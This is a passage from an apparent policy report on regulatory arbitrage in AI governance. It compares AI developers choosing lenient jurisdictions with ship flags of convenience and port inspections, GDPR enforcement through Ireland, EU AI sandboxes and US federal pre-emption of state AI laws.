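In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". As of September 2026, the law firm CMS listed no appeal ruling in its case tracker. If Getty wins, the import rule could apply to models trained anywhere, and so work much like a market-access rule. The court did not decide whether training on the pictures in Britain would have been legal.

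The EU AI Act addresses the same problem by regulating the sale of the model. It requires developers to have a copyright policy that includes a way to respect owners who have reserved their rights. The Act's preamble says this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage from weaker copyright rules abroad. The AI Office could therefore ask Stability for its policy without first proving where the servers were.

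However, the preamble helps courts interpret the law but does not create duties, so it doesn't settle the dispute over whether EU copyright law covers training abroad. A photographer would also gain less from the duty than from a successful lawsuit, because the AI Office can fine a developer that has no adequate policy, but the fine doesn't compensate anyone for the copied pictures.

### Data embassies

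A developer that trains a model abroad is normally subject to the law of the country where the data center is located. In a data embassy, a foreign state's law governs the data instead. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on an early example in 2017, so that Estonia would still have copies of its government databases if an attack disabled its servers at home.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published in April 2025, would extend the idea to commercial computing. A foreign government could have a data center for its own use under an agreement with Saudi Arabia. Private operators could also run centers under a foreign state's law. In the most flexible version, a "virtual hub," a cloud company would host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had approved. That state's courts could issue orders about the data.

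The draft could make regulatory arbitrage harder or easier. An American developer could not escape American rules by moving work to its data center near Riyadh if American law applied there. But if customers could choose which approved state's law applied, they might choose the least demanding. The draft deals mainly with control over data, and it's uncertain how far it would preserve a duty to test a model or report an accident. Even if it did, inspectors would need Saudi cooperation to enter the building.

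### Power, chips and distance

Light rules alone can't attract frontier training to a country that can't supply electricity soon. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that how quickly companies can get power matters most in their choice of site, ahead of energy prices and tax breaks. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, though shortages of grid capacity, slow permits and local opposition threaten that lead.

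New locations can grow quickly when power and chips are available. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data-center capacity rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Caijing. But such a location can lose its chip supply, as Nvidia's suspended shipments show. The chips are American-designed, so a developer that trains in Johor to escape American rules still depends on American permission. This dependence is also central to Redwood's argument that frontier companies can't leave.

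Distance is a minor obstacle to using data centers abroad. Training can happen far from users, although the chips within one run exchange data constantly and work best close together. For serving, the blogger kdwalmsley gives a round trip of 32.7 milliseconds between Shantou in southern China and Singapore in *“Experts” wrong again*. A data center 10,000 kilometers away adds about a tenth of a second per round trip at the speed of light in fiber. That delay could be awkward in a live voice conversation but hardly matters for an agent that works for an hour.

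Developers can rent computing across borders, so governments have a reason to jointly supervise the companies that provide it. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas by four reasons for international rules: harm that crosses borders, regulatory arbitrage, governments' unequal capacity to regulate, and the need for compatible systems. It finds strong benefits from international rules in five areas, including oversight of computing providers, and lower or mixed benefits in others, including the distribution of chips.

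The United States has used its control over chips to supervise foreign providers on its own. This works as long as developers everywhere want American technology, but Lau expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run. Rules shared by the countries with large data centers, such as a duty to check customers, would still work if the chips came from elsewhere.

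## Registering under a lenient flag: what happened to safety at sea

Shipowners can change the law that governs a ship without changing its crew, cargo or route. A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, called its flag state, and that country's law applies on board even in the middle of the Atlantic. Some countries sell registration to foreign owners, who have used it since the 1920s to avoid taxes, labor rules and inspections at home. But unlike profit booked in a tax haven, a ship regularly has to enter other countries' ports, and those countries now inspect it there.

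### How open registries attract ships

An open registry accepts owners from other countries and lets them hire seafarers of any nationality, according to The Maritime Executive's *Compliance Guardians*. Critics call its flag a flag of convenience. A Greek family can own a tanker through a Liberian company, hire Indian officers and Filipino sailors, and never send the ship to Liberia.

American owners began moving ships to Panama's registry in the 1920s. Panama allowed cheap foreign crews, and passenger ships under its flag could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened its registry in 1948 with the help of Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state. American managers who had run the Liberian registry later built up one for the Marshall Islands, which offered owners a similar service without the risks of Liberia's civil wars.

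These three registries are now the world's largest. At the start of 2026, Liberia had about 18% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, Panama 14% and the Marshall Islands 13%, according to *Maritime and other transport*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, while about 5,400 fly Liberia's, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

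On paper, a lenient flag offers little escape from safety rules. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction over its ships. Goodman notes in *The Regime for Flag State Responsibility in International Fisheries Law* that flag states' duties have grown to cover ship safety, crew training, pollution, security and seafarers' welfare. Most of the detailed standards come from treaties adopted under two UN agencies, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Labour Organization, so Liberia and Norway are supposed to enforce much the same rules.

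The difference between ship registries is how carefully they check. No binding international framework governs how countries register ships, as Infomarine's *IMO approves new guidelines on ship registration* points out, and the guidelines the IMO approved in April 2026 are voluntary.

Registries also earn fees, so strictness can cost them money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a registry charges 1,000 ships $20,000 a year each and collects $20 million. It then starts inspecting them properly, at $5,000 per ship, and the owners of 200 ships leave. The remaining 800 ships bring in $16 million, or $12 million after inspections. The registry loses $8 million a year, while most of the benefit goes to other countries whose coasts avoid an oil spill. Nik Winchester of Cardiff University's Seafarers International Research Centre concluded in 2003 that in this "market for flags" the profit motive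 ultimately prevails over effective regulation.

### Did lenient flags have more accidents?

*Flag states and safety* (Alderton and Winchester, 2002) compared the casualty rates of different flags, using Lloyd's records of accidents from 1997 to 1999. Flags of convenience had higher casualty rates than both ordinary national flags and second registers, which traditional maritime countries set up to keep owners from leaving by offering them easier terms. But flags of convenience varied considerably, and the newer, faster-growing ones were the most likely to have poor records. This fits registries' incentive to collect fees, since a new registry needs customers quickly and has little reputation to lose.

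The comparison can't show how many accidents the flags caused. Owners of old, badly maintained ships have the most reason to look for a lenient flag, and some of those ships would have had accidents under any flag. Even so, a registry that accepts ships others would refuse helps keep them at sea.

The large open registries now have better records than this history might suggest. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, rates flag states on 19 criteria, such as port inspection results and the treaties they have ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark. Shipowners have an interest in defending the flags they use, but port inspectors publish enough data to check their claim.

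### How ports inspect foreign ships

Under port state control, countries check whether visiting ships meet international standards. The best-known scheme is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which includes the maritime authorities of Canada and 26 European countries. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) describes the scheme and its results for 2025.

Suppose a cargo ship with a Togolese flag arrives in Antwerp. The authorities first consult its risk profile to help decide whether to board. If they do, an inspector checks the certificates, equipment and crew documents. The most common serious problems concern fire safety, and fire doors and similar openings alone account for about 3% of all faults. If the ship is unsafe, the port detains it until the owner fixes it, and the owner loses income each day it is held. Repeated detentions, or a failure to go to the agreed repair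 yard, can lead to a ban from ports throughout the region.

The result also counts against Togo. The Paris MoU adds up each flag's inspections and detentions over three years and places it on a white, grey or black list. Its yardstick is a detention rate of 7%, with a margin for chance. A flag with N inspections gets onto the white list if its detentions do not exceed

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645√(0.0651N)

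Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives a limit of about 369 detentions. It had 338, so it made the list.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
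| Togo | 213 | 28 | 13.1% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The Marshall Islands' detention rate is close to that of Greece, a traditional maritime country, while the rate for Comoros is about seven times as high. An open-registry flag is therefore a poor guide to a particular ship's condition. The white list is also lenient, since it includes Panama, whose detention rate is more than four times Norway's.

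Part of the gap between flags comes from the ships they register. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections and container ships in 2.0%, so a registry with many old cargo ships will look worse even if it is equally diligent. Inspectors also choose riskier ships more often, so these rates don't describe the whole fleet.

### Why some open registries raised their standards

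A ship can qualify as low risk if its flag is white-listed and has undergone an IMO audit, and if the ship meets the other conditions. Low-risk ships face fewer inspections, so their owners lose less time in port. A registry can now use a good safety record, as well as low fees, to attract shipowners.

Port inspections can reverse the result of the earlier example. Suppose that delays in port drive 500 of the 1,000 ships away from the lenient registry. Its income falls to $10 million, less than the $12 million it would keep by inspecting 800 ships properly. The registry now makes more money by being strict, even if it still gives no weight to damage on foreign beaches.

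*Flagging Standards* (2006), by the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, found that international organizations, governments and private groups could offset the savings from low standards by excluding substandard ships from the benefits of world trade. Ports could detain them, unions could take action against ships with poor labor conditions, and countries could refuse fish caught in breach of international agreements. Open registries came under pressure to improve, while traditional maritime countries relaxed their rules somewhat by creating second registers. DeSombre describes the outcome as a competition for the middle ground instead of the bottom.

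This history gives some support to both sides of the argument about exit. Owners who left strict registries pushed traditional maritime countries to relax some of their rules, as critics of exit would predict. Owners also got cheaper crews and simpler registration, and not every open registry became dangerous. But they had reason to value a careful registry once ports made it expensive to use a lax one, so competition between registries did not produce the better safety standards by itself.

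It is harder to say how much safer port inspections have made shipping. The Paris MoU detained ships in 688 of its 16,474 inspections in 2025, or 4.18%, up from 4.03% in 2024 and about 3% in 2019. It also banned 19 ships, the most since 2019. The Paris MoU found no single type of fault that explained the rise in detentions. Ships may have become less safe, or inspectors may have become better at picking out unsafe ones.

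Results elsewhere differ. Asia-Pacific ports carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025 while their detention rate continued to fall, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. Around the Black Sea, the rate rose to 9.07%, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that the Tokyo MOU considers its success proven because accidents have declined and the accident rate correlates strongly with the detention rate. But newer ships could also lower both rates, so the correlation is weak evidence that inspections prevent accidents.

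The United States has considered using its ports more aggressively. In May 2025 the Federal Maritime Commission began investigating open registries and foreign flagging rules. If the commission finds conditions unfavorable to American trade, it can charge foreign carriers up to $1 million per voyage or limit their visits to US ports, according to Global Financial Integrity. A commentary in Lloyd's List urged the more reputable open registries to press the worst ones to improve before governments stepped in.

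### Classification societies and insurers

Many flag states delegate some of this checking to classification societies, private organizations that survey ships and issue safety certificates on the state's behalf. This lets a small island country register thousands of ships without employing a large staff of surveyors.

The shipowner usually chooses and pays the classification society, which gives the society a reason to be lenient. The Paris MoU counters this by also publishing a record for each society. The record counts detentions in which the society was responsible for at least one of the serious faults. From 2023 to 2025, the Norwegian-based society DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, or 0.14%. The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273, or 4.0%. A flag state that wants to stay on the white list can use these figures to decide whose certificates to accept.

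Insurers have their own reason to care about safety, because they may have to pay for a wreck or a spill. Steamship Mutual, which insures shipowners, sends its members the Paris lists and suggests they may be useful for following inspection trends (*Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published*, 2026). An owner who can't get a respectable certificate or insurance will have trouble finding customers and lenders, even if the flag state accepts the ship.

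These private checks depend on the ship's papers being genuine. Fuel suppliers can no longer rely on a registration certificate to tell whether they may legally serve a ship, and governments may sanction them for supplying a ship they shouldn't have, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026).

### Labor and shipbreaking

Port control has done less for some crew members. About a fifth of the 51,797 faults that Paris MoU inspectors recorded in 2025 were breaches of the Maritime Labour Convention, which covers matters such as wages, food, accommodation and medical care. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body, argues in *Flag State Performance* that some flag states fail to ratify or enforce such protections and that the system favours anonymity over accountability.

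A special inspection campaign on pay and employment agreements in late 2024 had more favorable results. Inspectors checked 3,863 ships and detained 30 (0.8%) for serious faults in these areas. This low figure may miss some abuse, because unpaid wages are harder to detect than a faulty fire door, and sailors who fear losing their jobs may not mention them. The International Chamber of Shipping (2025), defending open registries before the American commission, argued that the labor convention and port inspections together police conditions on board.

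Port control also has less influence over a ship on its way to be scrapped, because it works by threatening future business that the ship no longer has. EU law requires ships with an EU flag to use approved recycling yards, but an owner can avoid this by selling the ship or changing its flag before the last voyage. According to UNCTAD, India, Bangladesh and Türkiye did 80% of the world's ship recycling in 2025. That figure doesn't show how many owners changed flags to avoid the EU rule or how safe each yard was.

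### False flags and the shadow fleet

Some ships have left the registration system altogether. A ship flies a false flag when it claims a nationality that no country has granted it. The IMO listed 587 such ships in November 2026, up from 529 in April, and nearly 40 countries had reported misuse of their flags, according to Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026). Fraudsters set up convincing websites for registries that don't exist. Malawi, which has no ship registry, became the false flag that Russia's sanctioned tankers used most, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia's Shadow Fleet Increases False Flags to Evade Sanctions*.

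Many of these ships belong to the shadow fleet, which carries oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela despite Western sanctions. The maritime data company Windward put the fleet at more than 2,100 vessels in early 2026, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*. CREA, a research organization that tracks Russian energy exports, counted 113 falsely flagged ships that carried €4.7 billion of Russian oil in the first nine months of 2025. The owners' main aim was to avoid sanctions, but safety suffered too. CREA's *Flags of inconvenience* (2025) warned that a false flag voids a ship's insurance, so taxpayers on the nearest coast could have to pay for a spill.

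CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) traces how Russian shadow vessels changed flags as governments closed one option after another. Under Western pressure, Barbados and Palau removed all the sanctioned Russian shadow vessels from their registries, and Panama removed almost two-thirds of those on its registry. The EU and Britain sanctioned the company that ran the Comoros registry, and registrations there collapsed. Many of the excluded tankers then adopted false flags, and the number flying them peaked at 101 in October 2025.

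This allowed European navies to intervene, because international law lets warships board a vessel on the high seas if they have good reason to suspect it has no nationality. Authorities boarded and detained 13 tankers in European or British coastal waters in the first half of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*. By the end of June, CREA counted only 45 falsely flagged ships in the Russian trade. The IMO's total rose over a similar period, but it covers false flags in every trade.

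The tankers then moved to a real flag, Russia's. CREA found that 107 vessels joined the Russian registry between January 2025 and June 2026, 87% of them already under sanctions. New registrations had slowed to three in June, but another 86 shadow vessels switched to Russia between July and early October, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). A decree Russia announced on December 3 makes registration even easier, including for foreign owners, and lets companies ask to hide information in the corporate register, according to gCaptain's *Russia's Putin Fast-tracks Ship Registrations to Expand Fleet* (2026). States cannot legally board a ship as stateless if it has a genuine Russian flag, as ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) explains.

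Registering a ship under a country's flag does not guarantee that anyone looks after it. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier Arctic Metagaz exploded in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board and drifted for more than a month. Russia mounted no salvage operation and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with it.

Port inspectors can do little about such ships, which may pass along European coasts without stopping. The Paris MoU suspended Russia's membership in 2022, and its inspectors checked Russian-flagged ships only four times in 2025. The pressure DeSombre describes, exclusion from ports, insurers and customers, works on owners who want access to them. A tanker owner with other buyers and the protection of a large state has less to lose. Exclusion still had some effect, since several open registries gave up paying customers to keep their standing with Western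 governments.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A developer that sells access to a model in Europe is in a similar position to a shipowner who needs European ports, because the AI Office can examine the model no matter where the developer is legally based. The history of shipping suggests that such checks can make a lenient home state less attractive, even if that state never changes its law.

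However, port inspectors apply standards that most flag states have accepted by treaty. A ship needs working fire doors in both Rotterdam and Yokohama, so an owner who fixes them for one port benefits in the other. Governments have no comparable treaty on tests for frontier models, so a developer that satisfies the AI Office may still have to start again elsewhere.

Port control also relies on a large number of inspections. The Paris MoU averages about 45 a day, and under the white-list formula a flag with one detention needs 73 inspections to qualify. There are too few frontier models to judge a country's AI rules this way, and one bad result could put a careful country on the black list by chance. Regulators would learn more by examining each developer closely and publishing its record.

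AI also lacks private enforcers as powerful as shipping's classification societies and insurers. A developer can sell a model without a safety certificate or liability insurance. If customers and investors began to demand both, a developer with a poor test result could lose business even in countries with no safety law. The certifiers would also need public scrutiny, because a developer could shop for an easy one, as a shipowner can.

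The comparison with shipping fails for open weights. Even a shadow tanker must sail past other countries' coasts and unload its oil somewhere, but a downloaded copy of a model never has to return to a place where regulators could check it.

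## Choosing the regulator: European data protection and AI oversight

When a shipowner changes flags, the main change is who inspects the ship. Technology companies in Europe have had a similar choice since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The GDPR applies across the EU and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, but national authorities enforce it. A company largely determines its lead authority by choosing where to put its European headquarters. The EU's AI Act instead put general-purpose models under a single enforcer in Brussels. In the United States, AI developers want a federal law that would override state laws.

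### How the one-stop shop works

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles personal data across borders answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment, instead of dealing with a separate authority in every country where it has users. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses the data, and has the power to carry out those decisions, that office is the main establishment instead.

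In 2019, France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million. Google had an Irish office, but the authority reasoned that the real decisions came from California, so Google had no main establishment in Europe and any national authority could act. That same week, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became its lead authority. Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok also answer to the Irish commission.

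OpenAI changed its data protection regulator during an investigation. Italy's authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, before OpenAI had a European headquarters. OpenAI then established one in Dublin. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined the company €15 million for past conduct and sent the file to the Irish authority, which would handle any continuing violations.

Suppose an Austrian complains about Facebook. The Austrian authority passes the complaint to the commission in Dublin, which investigates and writes a draft decision. Other authorities then have four weeks to object. If the commission rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, settles the dispute by a binding vote. The board can therefore correct a weak draft, but only after the lead authority has written one.

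Many of these companies came to Ireland years before the GDPR, attracted by low taxes and an English-speaking workforce, and most did not move there to escape it. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, sees a conflict of interest because Ireland wants to keep attracting these companies through its tax regime but also has to fine them.

### Ireland's enforcement record

In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the 164 major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The Austrian activist Max Schrems's 2013 complaint about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States was not finally decided until 2023, after going to the EU's highest court twice.

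The draft decisions are better evidence of leniency than the delays, because they show what Ireland would have done without its neighbors.

| Case | Fine Ireland proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalized advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook, data transfers to the United States (May 2023) | None | €1.2 billion |
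| TikTok, data transfers to China (2025) | No objections to the draft | €530 million |

The board's intervention raised the fine in the first three cases. In the advertising case, part of the increase was for a violation that Ireland had not found. The €1.2 billion fine was the largest under the GDPR. Ireland had proposed ordering Meta, Facebook's owner, to suspend the transfers, and thought that adding a fine would be disproportionate. Only four of the other authorities objected, but the board sided with them.

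Ireland's defenders can point to the roughly €4 billion in fines that its commission had imposed by the middle of 2025, far more than any other authority in Europe. The total is high partly because the largest companies are in Ireland, and the board accounts for well over €1 billion of it. Most of the money remained unpaid at the end of 2025, because companies have appealed many of the fines and an Irish court has to confirm a fine before the state can collect it.

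The commission also disputed the idea of a backlog. In 2022 it reported that it had concluded about 65% of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead authority since 2018. This figure and the campaigners' can both be right, because the campaigners counted major cases that needed a formal decision, while the commission counted all complaints, including those the complainant settled with the company. The commission also argued that a careful investigation is more likely to survive an appeal, which matters when the other side can afford years of litigation.

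The TikTok case suggests that the system improved. The Irish commission found that TikTok had failed to show that European users' data received adequate protection when staff in China had access to it. It proposed a large fine, and no other authority objected. After several public defeats at the board, the commission may have adjusted its drafts to what the other authorities would accept. One case can't prove this, and the commission may also find it easier to act against transfers to China than against an American company with thousands of Irish employees.

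Ireland's Data Protection Commission resisted some of this supervision. When the European Data Protection Board told it to widen an investigation into Meta, the commission challenged the order before the EU's General Court, which ruled in January 2025 that the board had the power to issue it. The lead authority therefore can't protect a company just by defining the investigation narrowly.

In late 2025 the EU adopted a procedural reform that sets deadlines for cross-border cases. From April 2027, authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate and submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The reform also sets common rules for which complaints an authority must accept. It does not change how the lead authority is determined, so a company can still choose its regulator through the location of its headquarters.

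A company with no office in the EU gets no lead authority, so every national regulator can pursue it. This should discourage companies from staying outside, but enforcement is weak against a company with no European assets to seize. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five EU regulators, according to Cerqueira Da Costa. The Irish system is slow, but the companies under it have European operations that a regulator can order them to change.

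### What the AI Act centralized

Under the AI Act, the European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, which it does through its AI Office. A developer faces the same enforcer whether it puts its European headquarters in Dublin, Paris or Valletta. If the same company makes both a model and an AI system built on it, the office can supervise the system too.

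National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including the high-risk uses whose duties the EU has postponed. For these systems, the Act borrows from product safety law and has no one-stop shop, so a company gains less from a friendly regulator at home than it does under the GDPR. If a Spanish company sells software that sorts job applications in Germany, the German authority can investigate the product and restrict it on the German market, even if the Spanish authority disagrees.

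Cerqueira Da Costa doubts that this will produce uniform enforcement, because national authorities will differ widely in capacity and the AI Office can only advise them. This somewhat overstates the weakness, because if one authority restricts a system and another objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. But the Commission has no decision to review until a national authority acts, so the procedure is better suited to correcting an authority that does too much than one that does nothing.

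### Shopping among sandboxes

The Act also requires every member state to set up or join a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies develop and test an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator started the first one for financial technology in 2016, and by 2024 about 70% of EU countries had copied it. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) warns that differences between national AI sandboxes could lead companies to "play sandbox arbitrage".

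Governments have reasons to compete for participants in their regulatory sandboxes. Ahern notes that countries hope opening a sandbox early will attract AI businesses and help their own companies reach the market sooner. Studies of financial technology have linked new sandboxes to higher venture investment, but this may be because governments open them where the industry is already growing.

Imagine a start-up whose software ranks job applicants. The Act requires human oversight, which the regulator running one country's sandbox might interpret as a person reviewing every rejection, while another country's regulator might accept a check of one in fifty. A start-up that processes 100,000 rejections a year would have to review all of them in the first sandbox and 2,000 in the second. It would prefer the second, even if it planned to sell mostly in the first country.

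During the tests, a company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act. The choice of regulator still matters after the tests end, because the company leaves the sandbox with a report that other authorities must take into account favorably when they assess the product. A lenient interpretation in one country can therefore influence how regulators treat the product elsewhere.

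However, the sandboxes offer companies less than a shipping registry or a tax haven does. Ahern notes that regulators cannot relax the law for participants, and that taking part does not create a legal presumption that a system complies. Companies may also worry about showing confidential material to a regulator. They can follow official technical standards instead, which may be quicker. If few companies apply, both the damage from sandbox shopping and the benefits of the sandboxes will be small.

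Ahern studied the 27 countries' preparations as they stood in June 2025, before most sandboxes had opened, so the arbitrage she describes is a prediction. She recommends common rules and guidance from the Commission and the AI Board, where all member states have a seat, but would keep the sandboxes national. Keeping them national seems reasonable, since a small company may get better help from a nearby regulator, and the danger comes more from conflicting interpretations than from having several regulators.

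### Federal pre-emption in the United States

American developers can't choose their regulator by moving their headquarters, as companies in the EU can by basing themselves in Ireland, because a law like New York's applies wherever they are based. They have instead sought relief from the federal government, since Congress can override state laws (pre-emption).

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI rules. LawAI, a legal research organization, said the moratorium would have replaced those state laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language that November.

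President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's where they conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the agency can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

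The campaign had effects even without a statute. Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI legislation partly because of the threat to broadband money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), although the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the onerous laws. Elsewhere, lawmakers in both parties kept introducing AI bills. In May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado weakened its law on high-risk uses of AI. The replacement relies on notifying the people affected and, in the privacy group's view, drops many important safety and testing requirements. No court had ruled on the suits, and Broadband Breakfast doesn't report any company leaving. The threat of litigation was enough to put a strict state law at risk, though Colorado's lawmakers already had doubts about the law.

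The laws on frontier models have survived, but New York's is weaker than the bill its legislature first passed. The June 2025 version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to remove the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90% and bring the text closer to California's SB 53.

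California may instead tighten its rules further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a working group how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Anthropic proposed letting the attorney general ask a court to halt a dangerous model, while OpenAI supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not such court orders (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). Both developers are subject to SB 53, and both used voice to ask for additions to it.

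### A ceiling or a floor

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal duties and limit the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed it from a broader draft they published in June, soon after Illinois passed its own frontier law. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, that timing was probably no coincidence, so the state laws may have pushed Congress toward federal safety rules.

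The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether they kept catastrophic risk acceptably low. Affiliates' revenue and spending would count, so a company could not get below these thresholds by splitting itself up.

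The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that failed to publish its framework for 100 days could owe $100 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. A federal law could therefore be stricter than the New York law it displaced.

In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. States would keep their general laws, child protections and rules for companies that use AI. Supporters want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LawAI opposed the June draft as written but said a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat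 stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

Trahan changed the terms after the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. In her November 19 summary, she calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days. New York requires reports within 72 hours, and California allows 15 days for most incidents. If Congress made its rule a ceiling, the deadline would be seven days everywhere, whereas a floor would let New York keep its 72 hours and shorten California's 15-day deadline to seven.

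A floor lets states do more, but it brings back some of the patchwork. Someone must also decide which law is more protective, and that is hard if a state demands faster reports with less detail.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not pre-empted state AI laws. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats plan many more AI bills when they take control in January (AsiaOne, 2026, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*), but any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party cannot wait for the 2028 election. New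 York's law will almost certainly take effect on January 1, before Congress can act.

### Executives who wanted less regulation

Some AI executives had donated heavily to Trump's campaign because they expected him to leave the industry alone. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June 2026, after the export order against Anthropic and the government's screening of users for OpenAI's new model, executives at frontier companies were telling Politico that this improvised oversight was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and that they now wanted formal rules.

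Their complaint is self-interested, and they made it during the disruption, but it shows a drawback that was missing from the case for deregulation. Removing a formal safety law leaves the government's other powers in place, and officials who become alarmed about a model will use whatever powers they have, as they did in June.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would limit such orders. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. But these limits would apply only to orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials might still use export controls by giving another reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign rival.

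### One enforcer or many

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the EU's 27 national authorities has a 5% chance of being too weak to enforce a rule, and that weakness in one country has nothing to do with weakness in another. The chance that at least one is weak is

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%

Suppose each of the 27 national authorities independently has a 5% chance of being weak. If companies can choose their lead authority, they have a 75% chance of finding at least one weak one. With a single central enforcer of the same average quality, the chance of weak enforcement is 5%. If all 27 can act against the same company, it escapes only when all of them are weak, which is practically impossible. But if each authority also has a 5% chance of being unreasonably strict, the company has a 75% chance of facing at least one that is. The one-stop shop spared companies that risk but exposed everyone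 else to weak enforcement.

Under central enforcement, companies no longer benefit from choosing a headquarters for its regulator. The EU can also gather scarce expertise in one place, instead of having twenty-seven small national teams compete for the same specialists. This matters more for frontier models than for ordinary privacy complaints, because few people can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good.

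The 5% risk is more serious than it looks because a weak central enforcer fails for every company at once. Outside pressure can also cause that weakness, since developers can concentrate their lobbying on one office, and a government that wants their investment can put pressure on it or keep it short of staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit is already small. A slow Irish investigation stood out partly because other authorities were issuing decisions under the same law, but no other authority enforces the same duties as the AI Office, so there is nothing to compare it with.

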